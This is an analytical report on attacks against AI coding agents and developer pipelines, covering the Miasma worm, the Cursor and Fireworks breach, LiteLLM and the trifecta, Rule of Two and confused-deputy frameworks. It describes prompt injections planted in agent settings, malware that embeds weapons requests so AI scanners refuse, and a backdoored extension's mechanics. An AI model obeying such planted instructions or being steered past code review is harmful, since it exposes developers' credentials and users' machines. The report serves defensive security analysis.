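Many owners had cleaned the default branch and overlooked the others. The maintainers of one project for installing a software testing platform removed the malicious settings on June 8, but three side branches still held the malware three days later. A new download normally opens on the default branch, so SafeDep's warning that anyone who downloads and opens one of the 123 repositories will run the malware is too broad. In a partly cleaned repository, a developer would first have to switch to an infected branch. The people most likely to do that work on the project, and they are also the most likely to have write access.

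### What the AI contributed

The attacker set five triggers in the mantine-datatable repositories, and only one was aimed at a model. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a setting made the agent's software run the malware at the start of a session, without involving the model. VS Code could run it when the developer opened the folder, even if no agent was installed. The attacker also changed the project's test command so that running the tests would start the malware. The trigger aimed at a model was a prompt injection in Cursor, an instruction that presented the malware as a routine part of project setup.

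A model that resisted prompt injection would therefore have helped Cursor users but done little for most users of the other agents, where the weakness was a convenience feature that runs a project's commands automatically. Ankura's *AI Coding Assistants and Trusted Developer Tools Become New Security Targets* describes similar flaws in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and three other agents. Those flaws also let a malicious repository run commands, and they were in how the agents' software handled settings, not in the models.

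SafeDep says that opening an infected project runs the malware with no further action by the developer. That probably overstates the danger for people who open a project for the first time in Claude Code, which now requires them to confirm first that they trust the folder. This step offers less protection to regular contributors, whose tokens the worm needs to keep spreading, because they may have trusted the folder months earlier.

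It is unclear how much of the worm's spread went through coding agents. Neither SafeDep nor Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, identifies a victim whose credentials the worm stole through an agent. The mantine-datatable maintainer probably lost his token to an ordinary malicious package, and in the Red Hat and other npm waves, the worm ran when someone installed a package. The configuration files gave the worm another way onto developers' machines, but the published cases do not show that it depended on them.

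The attackers also tried to interfere with the AI models that security teams use to inspect code. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers probably hoped that a model would refuse to process the file and so miss the malicious code below.

### The 73 Microsoft repositories

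On June 5, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Several news reports treated all of them as infected. The Hacker News wrote that the incident had compromised 73 projects, and Paganini and Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) made the same claim.

The public evidence of infection covers far fewer repositories than GitHub disabled. Kurmi describes one malicious change, to durabletask, part of a set of Microsoft tools for building applications. SafeDep found the worm's files there and in one other Microsoft repository, a collection of examples for training language models. More may have been infected, since the worm often hid on branches that the search did not cover. But GitHub's decision to disable a repository shows only that a person or an automated system flagged it as a risk.

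Nobody has explained how GitHub chose the 73 repositories. Kurmi checked 16 similar repositories not on the list, found them all still available, and concluded that GitHub had chosen its targets precisely. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* cites unrelated projects on the list, such as documentation for Windows drivers, as a sign that GitHub acted more broadly. GitHub might have disabled every repository that a compromised account could change, which would fit both observations, but neither GitHub nor Microsoft has confirmed this.

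The shutdown itself broke other companies' build pipelines that relied on a tool in one of the disabled repositories. The pipelines used the tool to install programs on Microsoft's cloud. Within hours, more than 20 developers complained on Microsoft's support forum. A Microsoft employee there first suggested a violation of GitHub's rules, then 12 minutes later blamed an "internal management issue."

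On June 8, Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had removed the repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and had restored some of them. By June 9, it had told Expert Insights that it had reviewed and restored them all. It had also notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded material from the affected repositories. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers it contacted, how many repositories had contained malware or whether anyone had lost credentials.

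### Whether Microsoft's first clean-up failed

Attackers had already compromised durabletask on May 19, when they used a stolen token to publish three malicious versions of the Python package on PyPI within 35 minutes, bypassing Microsoft's build pipeline. The package had roughly 417,000 downloads a month. The malicious versions ran only on Linux, where they stole cloud credentials and could move to other machines through AWS and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Less than two hours after the first version appeared, Microsoft confirmed that all three had been removed.

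OpenSourceMalware called the June incident a "re-compromise" and suggested that the attackers had never fully lost access. Cloudsmith also thought Microsoft had probably not replaced all the exposed credentials. Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack* notes that Microsoft has not confirmed this theory. OpenSourceMalware called the link between the shutdown and Miasma circumstantial, although SafeDep and Kurmi had by then found the worm's files in durabletask.

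Kurmi reports that the June change came from the same contributor's account as the May attack, and gives three possible explanations. A token from May might still have worked. The contributor might have replaced every token and then lost the new ones by opening an infected repository. Or the attacker might have used another person's token and put the contributor's name on the change.

The third possibility should get more weight than it usually does, because the worm routinely disguised its changes. SafeDep examined 808 malicious changes in other infected repositories, and all but three carried a real maintainer's name, so the name on a change is poor evidence of whose token made it. Kurmi does have some further evidence. GitHub also disabled the contributor's personal copy of a related project, which suggests that GitHub suspected the account too.

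It remains plausible that the clean-up was incomplete, even if it was done carefully. The mantine-datatable maintainer also replaced his tokens in May but missed one. Microsoft could settle the question by saying which token the attacker used in June and when it was issued.

### TeamPCP and the problem of attribution

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a financially motivated group that it tracks as UNC6780 and TeamPCP. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group has compromised packages on npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, a registry for ready-to-run software. The group steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. A company whose credentials were stolen could therefore be attacked again by the buyers.

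The group's malware, which Google calls DUSTMAKER, hides files in coding agents' settings folders, where they look like ordinary project clutter. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that these files included instructions meant to make AI assistants run the attackers' commands. Google also found that the malware took tokens from the memory of build pipelines and used them to publish packages that passed automated trust checks. This closely matches Miasma, though neither Coker nor SiliconANGLE uses that name.

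The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a notice issued on July 2, lists Miasma among the malware that TeamPCP used. Wiz, Microsoft and the research group Unit 42 had been more cautious a month earlier. Hartman reports that all three traced the Red Hat malware to Mini Shai-Hulud but warned that a copycat might be responsible. The FBI does not explain in its notice why it attributes Miasma to TeamPCP, but it may have unpublished evidence.

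Investigators often link attacks by finding the same distinctive code in each. That method became much weaker on May 12, when TeamPCP published its worm's code, because anyone could then produce malware with the same features. Datadog Security Labs (2026) found that the published code could already use AI agents to stay on a machine and add provenance signatures to packages. Any competent imitator could therefore have used it to build malware with these two features, which are among Miasma's most striking.

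Shared accounts and servers are better evidence, since publishing code does not give others control of them. Kurmi connects the May attack on durabletask to TeamPCP through a web address the group had used before. His timeline also shows stolen data arriving in a GitHub account on May 19, and SafeDep found Miasma using the same account on June 3. This makes it fairly likely that TeamPCP, or someone with access to its accounts, took part in the attacks on source repositories. The evidence is weaker for the Red Hat wave, where the published case rests mainly on similar code.

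Later attacks will probably be even harder to attribute, because someone published what appears to be Miasma's own code in June. The code, which Dataminr describes, contains settings for 15 AI coding tools, far more than researchers had seen the worm target.

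## Cursor, October 2026: credentials in agent logs and a backdoored extension

On October 29, 2026, an attacker put a backdoored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace that supplies extensions to Cursor, an AI code editor. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The attacker had started with a key that could only read files in one storage area. Old records of coding agents' sessions in that area contained working credentials, which the attacker used to reach Cursor's internal services and then the marketplace.

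### The key that Fireworks exposed

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies and helps them train their own. Cursor had given it a key to a cloud storage bucket that the two companies used to share data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, blames Fireworks for exposing the key, which the attacker then used to copy data from the bucket.

Fireworks has disclosed two intrusions. On October 6, it found somebody using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder reached settings for customers' evaluation jobs, including keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. The second intrusion began on October 23 at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, the intruder used the provider to enter those machines and reach more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks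 says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The second breach involved tens of thousands of files, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin.

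Neither company has said which intrusion exposed Cursor's key. The first seems somewhat more likely, because that intruder was taking stored keys, but David notes that nobody has publicly attributed Cursor's losses and those of other Fireworks customers to a single break-in. Fireworks has not explained how anyone obtained its internal credentials.

Fireworks blames the first intrusion on a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. A different group may have attacked Cursor. Google's investigators, quoted by Greig, found that some groups in this trade specialize in breaking in and then hand the access to others.

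In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. A month later, it announced that the intruder had reached datasets and incomplete models in a limited number of accounts. A customer who treated the first bulletin as final would have underestimated the possible loss for a month.

### From old sessions to the marketplace

The bucket held traces, step-by-step records of a coding agent's actions and inputs during a session. Most dated from 2025. They came from people who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them. The attacker obtained traces from fewer than 0.05% of users, and API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of customers. Cursor does not give the underlying counts. The percentages also do not show what share of the traces contained a credential, because one counts users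 and the other counts customers.

The attacker used credentials from the traces to enter several online services that Cursor uses for its own work. At least one of those credentials probably came from a Cursor employee's session with the agent. The percentages are a poor measure of the damage, because exposing one employee's session could do more harm than exposing thousands of customers' sessions.

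The attacker found archived source code, some support emails, usage figures, contact details and summaries of agent conversations in the internal services. They also found credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team, so a customer with no traces in the bucket could still have had a key stolen.

The attacker then used a credential from this internal data to change the extension marketplace. Cursor has not said where in the data the credential was. It was plausibly in the archived code, because private repositories often contain secrets, as the Nx attack showed. Cursor has since started scanning all its repositories for secrets, but this doesn't confirm that guess, because it has extended the scans to other internal data too.

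The original key was read-only, like the GitHub token in Cline's issue-sorting workflow, so the attacker could not alter the bucket's contents. But a read-only key to a store of credentials still lets its holder read those credentials and use them to access other systems, where they may allow changes.

Cursor describes detecting the intruder before it describes the false extension, but doesn't date the detection. If the events happened in that order, the attacker tampered with the marketplace while Cursor was already replacing credentials. Cursor replaced the riskiest ones first, and either had not reached the marketplace credential or did not know that the attacker had it. Cursor blocked the last attempt it saw, on November 1.

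### Why session records collect credentials

An agent's software sends the model the result of every step, and many products also save those results. AI Productivity reports that Claude Code, for example, keeps an unencrypted text record on the developer's disk of the user's prompts, the model's replies, the output of every command and the contents of every file it reads.

Suppose the web shop's developer asks an agent why the shop cannot connect to its database. The agent opens the configuration file and corrects a typo in the database address. The same file contains the database password, so the password is now in the session record too, even though the agent followed its instructions and made no mistake.

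Tools that the agent runs can add more secrets. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills and found security issues in 520 (3.1%). The most common cause, accounting for 73.5% of the vulnerability patterns, was printing values to check that a program works. In an ordinary program, this output might appear briefly on a screen, but an agent's software captures it and passes it to the model. Somebody can then retrieve the credential just by asking the agent about it.

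Any one skill is still unlikely to leak a credential this way. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched a larger collection and flagged 2,511 skills, 5.16% of the total, that might print a credential. The researchers confirmed only 22 leaks and estimated from a sample of the unclassified cases that there were about 125 more. They inspected the code without running it, so they missed secrets that appear only while a skill is running. They report that the earlier study confirmed 352 leaks by running skills.

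Even the higher figure is only about 2% of the skills tested, but a company that stores very large numbers of sessions will accumulate some credentials at almost any realistic rate. Both studies leave out secrets that the agent reads from the developer's own files, as in the web shop example, so they do not measure how often whole sessions contain credentials. Removing credentials before storage would reduce the danger, although *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* lists redacting printed output as an open problem.

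### Harm after the session ends

An agent's access normally ends when the developer closes the agent, but a credential in the session record may still work long afterwards. Any trace from 2025 was at least nine months old by the time of the October attack. Developers who had since restricted their agents or stopped using Cursor could still have had a working key in the bucket.

People are slow to revoke credentials even when a leak is public. Sonar's *your secrets are leaking to ai coding agents* cites Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that secrets leaked in public repositories took a median of 94 days to deal with. A credential in a private log may well stay valid longer, because its owner has no reason to think anyone else has seen it. Cursor sent affected customers a list of the keys to replace and asked the services that issued the keys to revoke them. Many victims of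 the Nx attack had received no such warning.

Session records could also carry a developer's secret from the laptop to Cursor, and then to the bucket that Fireworks could read. The developer may never have heard of Fireworks and could not have judged its security. Restricting the agent's network access would not have prevented this, because the agent has to send what it reads to the model's provider to work.

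Other Fireworks customers lost different kinds of data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the exposed files included chats with the AI assistant in Notion's workspace software, and that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. Most of the chats had no labels showing who wrote them and did not include the assistant's tool results. That probably made them less dangerous than coding agents' traces, since a chat without tool results contains a password only if someone typed it or the assistant repeated it. Notion still told affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into a chat.

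According to David, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read Uber drivers' license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts did not go off. The breach did not involve session records. Stan's *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (2026) reports that state filings counted nearly 7,900 affected people by November 15. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a proposed class action that a former driver filed against Fireworks on November 17, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate.

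The Cursor attack shows that an agent can widen the range of harm while working correctly, because the software around it keeps copies of what it reads. People create the same risk when they email a password to a support team, and Cursor lost some credentials that way. But an agent reads far more than most people would paste into an email, and its user may not know what those copies contain. No published account describes an agent obeying the attacker at any stage of the attack, so the case is not evidence about prompt injection or about how often models follow malicious instructions.

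### The false Claude Code extension

Cursor's marketplace copies extensions from Open VSX into a cache and delivers them from there. The attacker replaced cached copies of the Claude Code extension. The originals on Open VSX stayed clean, so checking Anthropic's release there would not have revealed the tampering. Unlike the attacker in the Cline case, this one did not need a publisher's token, and unlike the one in the Amazon Q case, did not need access to the publisher's source code.

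Microsoft said that neither its own marketplace nor the npm package had ever carried the malicious code, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Before that statement, on the day after the attack, Hall (2026) wrote in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that the same version had also disappeared from npm and the VS Code registry, which might have suggested that those copies were infected too.

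The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, and the rest of the file looked like the normal product. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code gathered details about the computer and its user, including the names of environment variables but apparently not their values, and sent a report to the attacker's server. The code then tried to let the attacker log in remotely over SSH by adding the attacker's login key, switching on the computer's remote login service and opening a connection for the attacker to use. It also set the connection to keep restarting.

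This was an ordinary backdoor hidden in an agent's software. Neither Cursor nor Hall describes any attempt to give Claude instructions, and the attacker did not need to, because an editor extension already has the user's permissions. With a working remote login, the attacker could have read the developer's source code and credentials directly. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) traces the May 2026 theft of GitHub's internal repositories to the tampered Nx Console extension, and says someone reportedly offered the repositories for sale on a criminal forum.

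The fake Claude Code extension probably did much less harm. Turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the editor normally lacks, and the code had no way to get them. Hall also found programming errors in the macOS and Windows versions of this step, and on a Mac the code usually did not even attempt it.

Cursor concluded that the step would fail unless the user had started the editor with administrator rights, which would be highly unusual. Hall identifies a more ordinary exception. If a Mac's owner had already turned on remote login, the attacker could have entered the machine without administrator rights. It is unknown how many affected users had that setting on, and neither source reports an actual login through the backdoor.

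On the other machines, the code could still add the attacker's key, install files that kept it running and send out the computer's details. Uninstalling the extension might leave those files behind. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, which broke the remote connection, but still advised affected users to replace their credentials.

The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit based on requests for particular cached versions, and the code may have run on far fewer machines. On October 29, Cursor named only version 2.1.313 and said it had no evidence that other versions were affected. It later added version 2.1.312 without changing the limit. The original count may already have included both versions, but Cursor has not explained why the limit stayed the same.

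### What the attacker did not reach

Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production systems, customers' code repositories or the keys it uses to sign releases. The source code the attacker opened was archived and no longer in production. Cursor ships its editor from a separate code hosting system, which the attacker never entered.

That separation probably prevented a much larger incident. If the archived and current code had been in one system, and the stolen credentials had allowed changes to both, the attacker might have added a backdoor to the editor itself. An official update could then have carried it to Cursor's users generally, instead of the few thousand who requested one extension that day. The attacker would still have had to get the change through Cursor's release process. Secure signing keys might not have stopped it there, because a company's own pipeline can sign malicious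 code, as Red Hat's did in the Miasma attack.

Using two hosting systems helps only if a credential for one does not give access to the other. The marketplace cache lacked that protection. A credential in Cursor's internal data was enough to change the programs that the cache delivered to developers' machines.

Cursor is the only public source for most of these limits. It hired outside forensics experts and checked every other extension in the marketplace. Its account is specific enough that later evidence could contradict it, though reports over the following ten days did not. But Cursor had already had to correct its first list of affected versions, and it has not published the experts' findings.

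## Why combined access widens the damage

The attacker in the Cursor incident started with a key that could only read files and ended up able to replace software on other people's computers. The attackers in the other four incidents also got well beyond their starting points. In the table, "access used" means the permissions that took each attacker from the starting point to the furthest system they reached.

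| Incident | Starting point | Access used | Harm done | Furthest system reached | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | GitHub token exposed by a build pipeline | Write access to the extension's repository | No known loss | Users' computers, where the code ran but failed | A syntax error, then a clean release |
| Nx, August 2025 | Pull request title that ran as code | npm publishing token, then victims' GitHub tokens and one company's pipeline | Theft of credentials, exposure of private code, deletion of one company's production systems | That company's AWS account | Removal of the packages, bulk revocation of GitHub tokens, the company's own response |
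| Cline, February 2026 | Probably an issue that an AI agent read | Commands on the runner, shared build cache, npm token | Unwanted software on users' computers | Users' computers | A clean release eight hours later |
| Miasma, June 2026 | Stolen logins, including a token nobody had revoked | Write access to repositories and pipelines | Theft of credentials, infection of at least 123 repositories | Other developers' computers and projects | Takedowns and clean-ups, many of them incomplete |
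| Cursor, October 2026 | Read-only storage key | Credentials in session records, internal services, marketplace cache | Theft of session records and credentials, backdoored extension for up to 5,000 users | Users' computers | Withdrawal of the extension, replacement of credentials |

In every case, at least one credential gave more access than the task required or still worked when it should not have. Each attack also went through a channel that developers trust to deliver code, so it reached people who had never dealt with the attacker.

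The incidents differ most in what the AI did. Cline is the only case in which a model probably let the attacker in by following instructions in a stranger's text. The Nx malware used agents for a secondary search, one of Miasma's triggers targeted a model, and no agent is known to have carried out the attacker's instructions in the Amazon Q and Cursor attacks. None of the five attacks ended because a model refused or a developer declined a prompt.

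### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, a month before the Amazon Q release, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explained why three of an agent's abilities are much more dangerous together than apart: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", makes the argument in five steps.

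1. A model follows instructions in the text it reads and cannot reliably tell whether they came from its user or from a stranger.
2. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent can therefore sometimes choose what the agent does.
3. The agent can do only what its tools and permissions allow.
4. If it can read private data, the attacker can make it collect that data. If it can also communicate with the outside, the attacker can make it send the data out.
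5. An agent with all three abilities is therefore open to theft, and taking away any one of them closes this route.

Most of the dispute is about the first two steps. Willison wrote that a model told by a web page to email out private data would very probably do so. That now looks too strong for the best models, since four of the five that Nakibly and Babo tested ignored every attack collected from public projects. But the argument holds even if attacks succeed only occasionally, and attackers can adapt their text until something works. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes an October 2025 study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted attacks to 12 published defenses. They defeated most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although attackers' success rates against most of them had originally been reported as near zero.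 People in an online competition beat all 12.

Willison's example of the full combination in one tool is a connector that let agents use GitHub. It could read issues written by strangers, access private repositories and create pull requests that strangers could see. More often, people assemble the combination from several tools, each of which may be safe alone.

Willison found that vendors usually fixed these flaws by blocking the route an attacker could use to send data out, which is easier than making a model immune to malicious text. They can do this only for products they control. If a developer connects one company's agent to a second company's database tool and a third company's messaging tool, no vendor is responsible for the combination.

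### Destruction, backdoors and the Rule of Two

The trifecta explains data theft but not destruction or backdoors, which do not require the agent to send data out. Willison later acknowledged this limit and said that prompt injection can cause "even nastier" harm.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

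- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as by deleting a file, merging code or making a payment. This property covers the deletion of a production database, which the trifecta leaves out. An agent that needs all three properties should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check.

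Willison welcomed the rule but soon noticed that Meta's diagram marked it as safe to combine untrustworthy input with the ability to change state. Writing as simonw in an online discussion of his article, he objected that this pair can do harm even without access to anything private. He seems right. Suppose an agent reads strangers' issues for an open-source project and can also merge code. The code is public, so the agent has no secrets to steal, but an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor in software that thousands of people run.

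Meta could reply that a repository with thousands of users is a sensitive system, in which case the agent has all three properties. The rule would then work, but only for developers who recognized the repository as sensitive. Cline's issue-sorting agent shows how hard that can be, because its permissions looked modest and the danger came from a cache it shared with another job. Meta has since revised the diagram and describes the rule as a minimum.

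Miasma would also have been a problem for one of Meta's own examples, a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only material from trusted authors. Miasma usually put a real maintainer's name on its changes, so a filter that relied on author names would have let nearly all of the changes through. Checking which account made each change would work better, but not when the attacker has stolen a trusted person's login.

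Limiting the rule to a single session leaves another gap. An agent without access to anything private might read an attacker's web page and save a note in the project. In a later session, an agent with production access might read that note and treat it as trusted. Each session follows the rule, but together they give the attacker a route from the web page to production.

Meta says the rule does not deal with excessive privileges and should supplement the older principle of giving a program only the permissions it needs. This limitation matters because excessive privileges played a part in most of the five incidents.

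### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their permissions for other people long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the company's compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in its own folder to record statistics.

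The same folder held Tymshare's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources," the customer and the company, and no way to keep them apart. He called it a confused deputy. He noted that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its author wrote it. It became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission, and nobody could have discovered the danger without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

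A coding agent can become dangerous in the same way. Letting it read strangers' issues may be fairly safe while it can only add labels. Once someone gives it a publishing token for an unrelated task, the same issues can lead to a malicious release, even though the agent reads them just as it did before. The agent is also easier to confuse than the compiler was, because the compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own instructions.

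Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), named for the year of the Tymshare incident, predicts that AI agents will produce many more confused deputies. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorized. Tymshare's operating system likewise treated the compiler's permission as sufficient.

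Hardy's idea fits the first step of the Cline attack very well, since the stranger chose the command and the workflow supplied the permission to run it. It does not fit a thief who copies a token and uses it from another computer, because the thief uses the token directly, without a deputy. Much of the damage in the Nx, Miasma and Cursor attacks came from this simpler misuse.

### Local, network and repository access

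Suppose the agent on the web shop developer's laptop obeys an attacker's text. The table shows what the attacker could do if the agent had only the listed access to the laptop, the internet and the shop's repository.

| Agent's access | Harm it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Local | Erasing files, leaving a backdoor in the developer's settings |
| Network | Sending out whatever the developer has typed or pasted into the session |
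| Repository | Planting a backdoor in the shop's code, deleting unfinished work |
| Local and network | Stealing files and credentials, giving the attacker remote control |
| Local and repository | Copying the laptop's secrets into the repository, hiding a backdoor in both places |
| Network and repository | Stealing private code |
| All three | Using stolen credentials on other systems, stealing from the laptop and spreading malicious code in one attack |

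Most of the thefts in the table require more than one kind of access. A compromised agent can cause destruction or plant a backdoor with just one kind, and in those cases extra access mainly increases the number of systems and people affected.

The kinds of access in the table also overlap, because an agent that can write to a repository may be able to send data out through it. The Nx malware uploaded stolen files to public repositories in its victims' own accounts, and the GitHub connector in Willison's example could leak private code through a pull request. A company that blocks its agents' internet access but lets them push code may still lose data. If the agent can push only to a private repository, the attacker also needs a way to read it, unless the agent has a token that can create public repositories.

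A stored credential can turn local access into all three kinds of access. The web shop's developer might give the agent no GitHub or web tool. But if the laptop holds a key for the repository and commands can connect to GitHub, the agent can use the key from the command line. Blocking the connection during the session helps, but a backdoor in the terminal settings could still use the key the next time the developer opened a terminal. An attacker may be able to do far more with the agent than its list of tools suggests.

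### Counting what one laptop can reach

The range of harm depends on the credentials on the laptop and any further credentials stored on the systems they open. One way to estimate it is to map the systems, with a link wherever control of one gives an attacker a way into another.

In a hypothetical version of the web shop, the developer's laptop holds a key for the shop's repository and a token for publishing its checkout package to a registry. Changes to the repository run in the build pipeline and on a colleague's laptop when she updates her copy. The pipeline can publish the same package and log in to the production servers, which can change the customer database and its backups. The colleague's laptop holds a key for the warehouse software's repository.

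The laptop has direct links to only two systems, but an attacker who follows all nine links can reach eight. The next table shows how many systems the attacker can still reach if the company removes only one link.

| Link removed | Systems still within reach |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Developer's laptop to shop repository | 1 |
| Developer's laptop to package registry | 8 |
| Shop repository to build pipeline | 4 |
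| Shop repository to colleague's laptop | 6 |
| Build pipeline to package registry | 8 |
| Build pipeline to production servers | 5 |
| Production servers to customer database | 7 |
| Production servers to backups | 7 |
| Colleague's laptop to warehouse repository | 7 |

Removing the laptop's link to the repository protects seven systems, but the developer needs that link to do their job. Removing the link from the repository to the pipeline helps the next most, because the servers, the database and the backups all lie beyond it. In the Nx case, UNC6426 followed much the same path, from an employee's laptop through GitHub and the pipeline to the production databases.

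Deleting the publishing token from the laptop would not protect the registry in this example, because the attacker could still publish through the pipeline. The company would have to close both routes. Cline had a similar problem when it required approval for official releases but left a token in the nightly job that could publish them without approval.

These counts weight all systems equally, but some matter more than others. Cutting the link to the backups protects only one system, but it may determine whether the shop can recover if its database is deleted. The counts also hold only if every step succeeds. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the attacker would complete all four steps to the customer database about 41% of the time. The attacker would reach the registry about 90% of the time if they could try the stolen token and, if that failed, go through the pipeline.

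### Whether ordinary malware could do as much

The map would be the same for a malicious program running under the developer's account, which could read the same two credentials and follow the same nine links. This raises the question of whether an AI agent adds anything.

Plenty of evidence supports this objection. In the Nx attack, ordinary code collected far more working credentials than the agents did. An agent should have an advantage in finding secrets in unusual places, but attackers have reduced it by lengthening the list of places their code searches. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026) reports that the worm now checks 469 places, including build tools, cloud settings and the configuration of AI tools. Miasma did not need a model to spread quickly either. It infected 32 Red Hat packages in 72 seconds, according to iThome's *Miasma蠕蟲原始碼外洩，供應鏈攻擊工具包現身GitHub*.

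Attackers also seem to treat coding agents as one target among many. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found that Miasma could start from the settings of three AI tools (Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor), the VS Code editor and three ordinary package managers. Pandya's *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (2026) describes a Ruby package that ran when someone installed it, as malicious packages usually do. It stole credentials, tampered with AI coding tools and could wipe files if the victim revoked a stolen GitHub token.

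The objection is therefore right about how far an attacker can get from a laptop they already control. But an agent can change how the attacker first gains access, and it can increase the number of systems the attacker can reach.

Malware has to run before it can do anything, which usually requires someone to install a package or open a project. An agent, however, may run a command because of something it reads. Everyone who can write text that the agent will see therefore has a possible route to the laptop or pipeline where it runs. At Cline, anyone with a GitHub account could write such text.

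Only one of the five incidents is likely to have begun this way, and a pipeline can have the same weakness without AI. In the Nx attack, a script ran a pull request title as code. A developer can fix such a script so that it never does this, but nobody has found a way to make a model ignore every malicious instruction. This weakness is the most important risk an agent adds, although the evidence for it comes mainly from controlled tests.

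**Unattended running** adds less to the damage. Malware also runs without approval, and build pipelines ran unsupervised long before they included agents. An agent may make an attack harder to notice, because a developer used to seeing it run dozens of commands will probably not notice one more. None of the five incidents clearly depended on unattended running.

Malware has to reach a laptop to steal a password from it, but the attacker in the Cursor case found passwords in copies of old session records kept elsewhere. Because of those copies, the map also includes the agent's maker and any company the maker shares data with. Other AI software can create such copies by accident. For example, LiteLLM disclosed that one of its safety-check features could write customers' API keys into logs in plain text.

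In the five incidents, agents probably gave attackers one way in and one store of credentials, and made one theft slightly larger. This contribution is modest, but the public record may understate it, because all five incidents involved widely used software and left traces that outside researchers could examine. If an attacker used a web page to steal one developer's keys, the developer might never find out how, and nobody would publish an analysis.

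### The LiteLLM key theft

The theft of LiteLLM's credentials in October 2026 is a useful test of the pattern because it was not one of the five incidents the pattern is based on. The company had software for connecting programs to AI models, and it also ran an experimental platform where coding agents worked in the cloud and proposed changes to its GitHub repositories.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by Jensen and Wang (2026), two of the company's employees, traces the attack to May 27, when someone accidentally included the platform's master key in a public file. The company soon removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the agents' GitHub token.

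That token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full control of every repository. The agents needed only a small fraction of that access, because their job was to propose changes. The attacker used the token to run jobs in the company's build pipelines that sent out stored secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The Hacker News reports that the attacker deleted the records of these jobs within minutes. The attacker also obtained tokens for other internal systems and looked mainly for keys to AI models.

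On October 21, the attacker changed the release process to take code from a malicious repository. The attacker could not get approval for this change, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection that required it. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to release fixes faster, and any two engineers could now approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway.

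LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version, as Red Hat's had in the Miasma attack. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes after it appeared on PyPI, and PyPI blocked it after an hour and 44 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads, which probably overstates the number of affected machines for the same reasons as in the Cline case. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they could use. When Martin wrote, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

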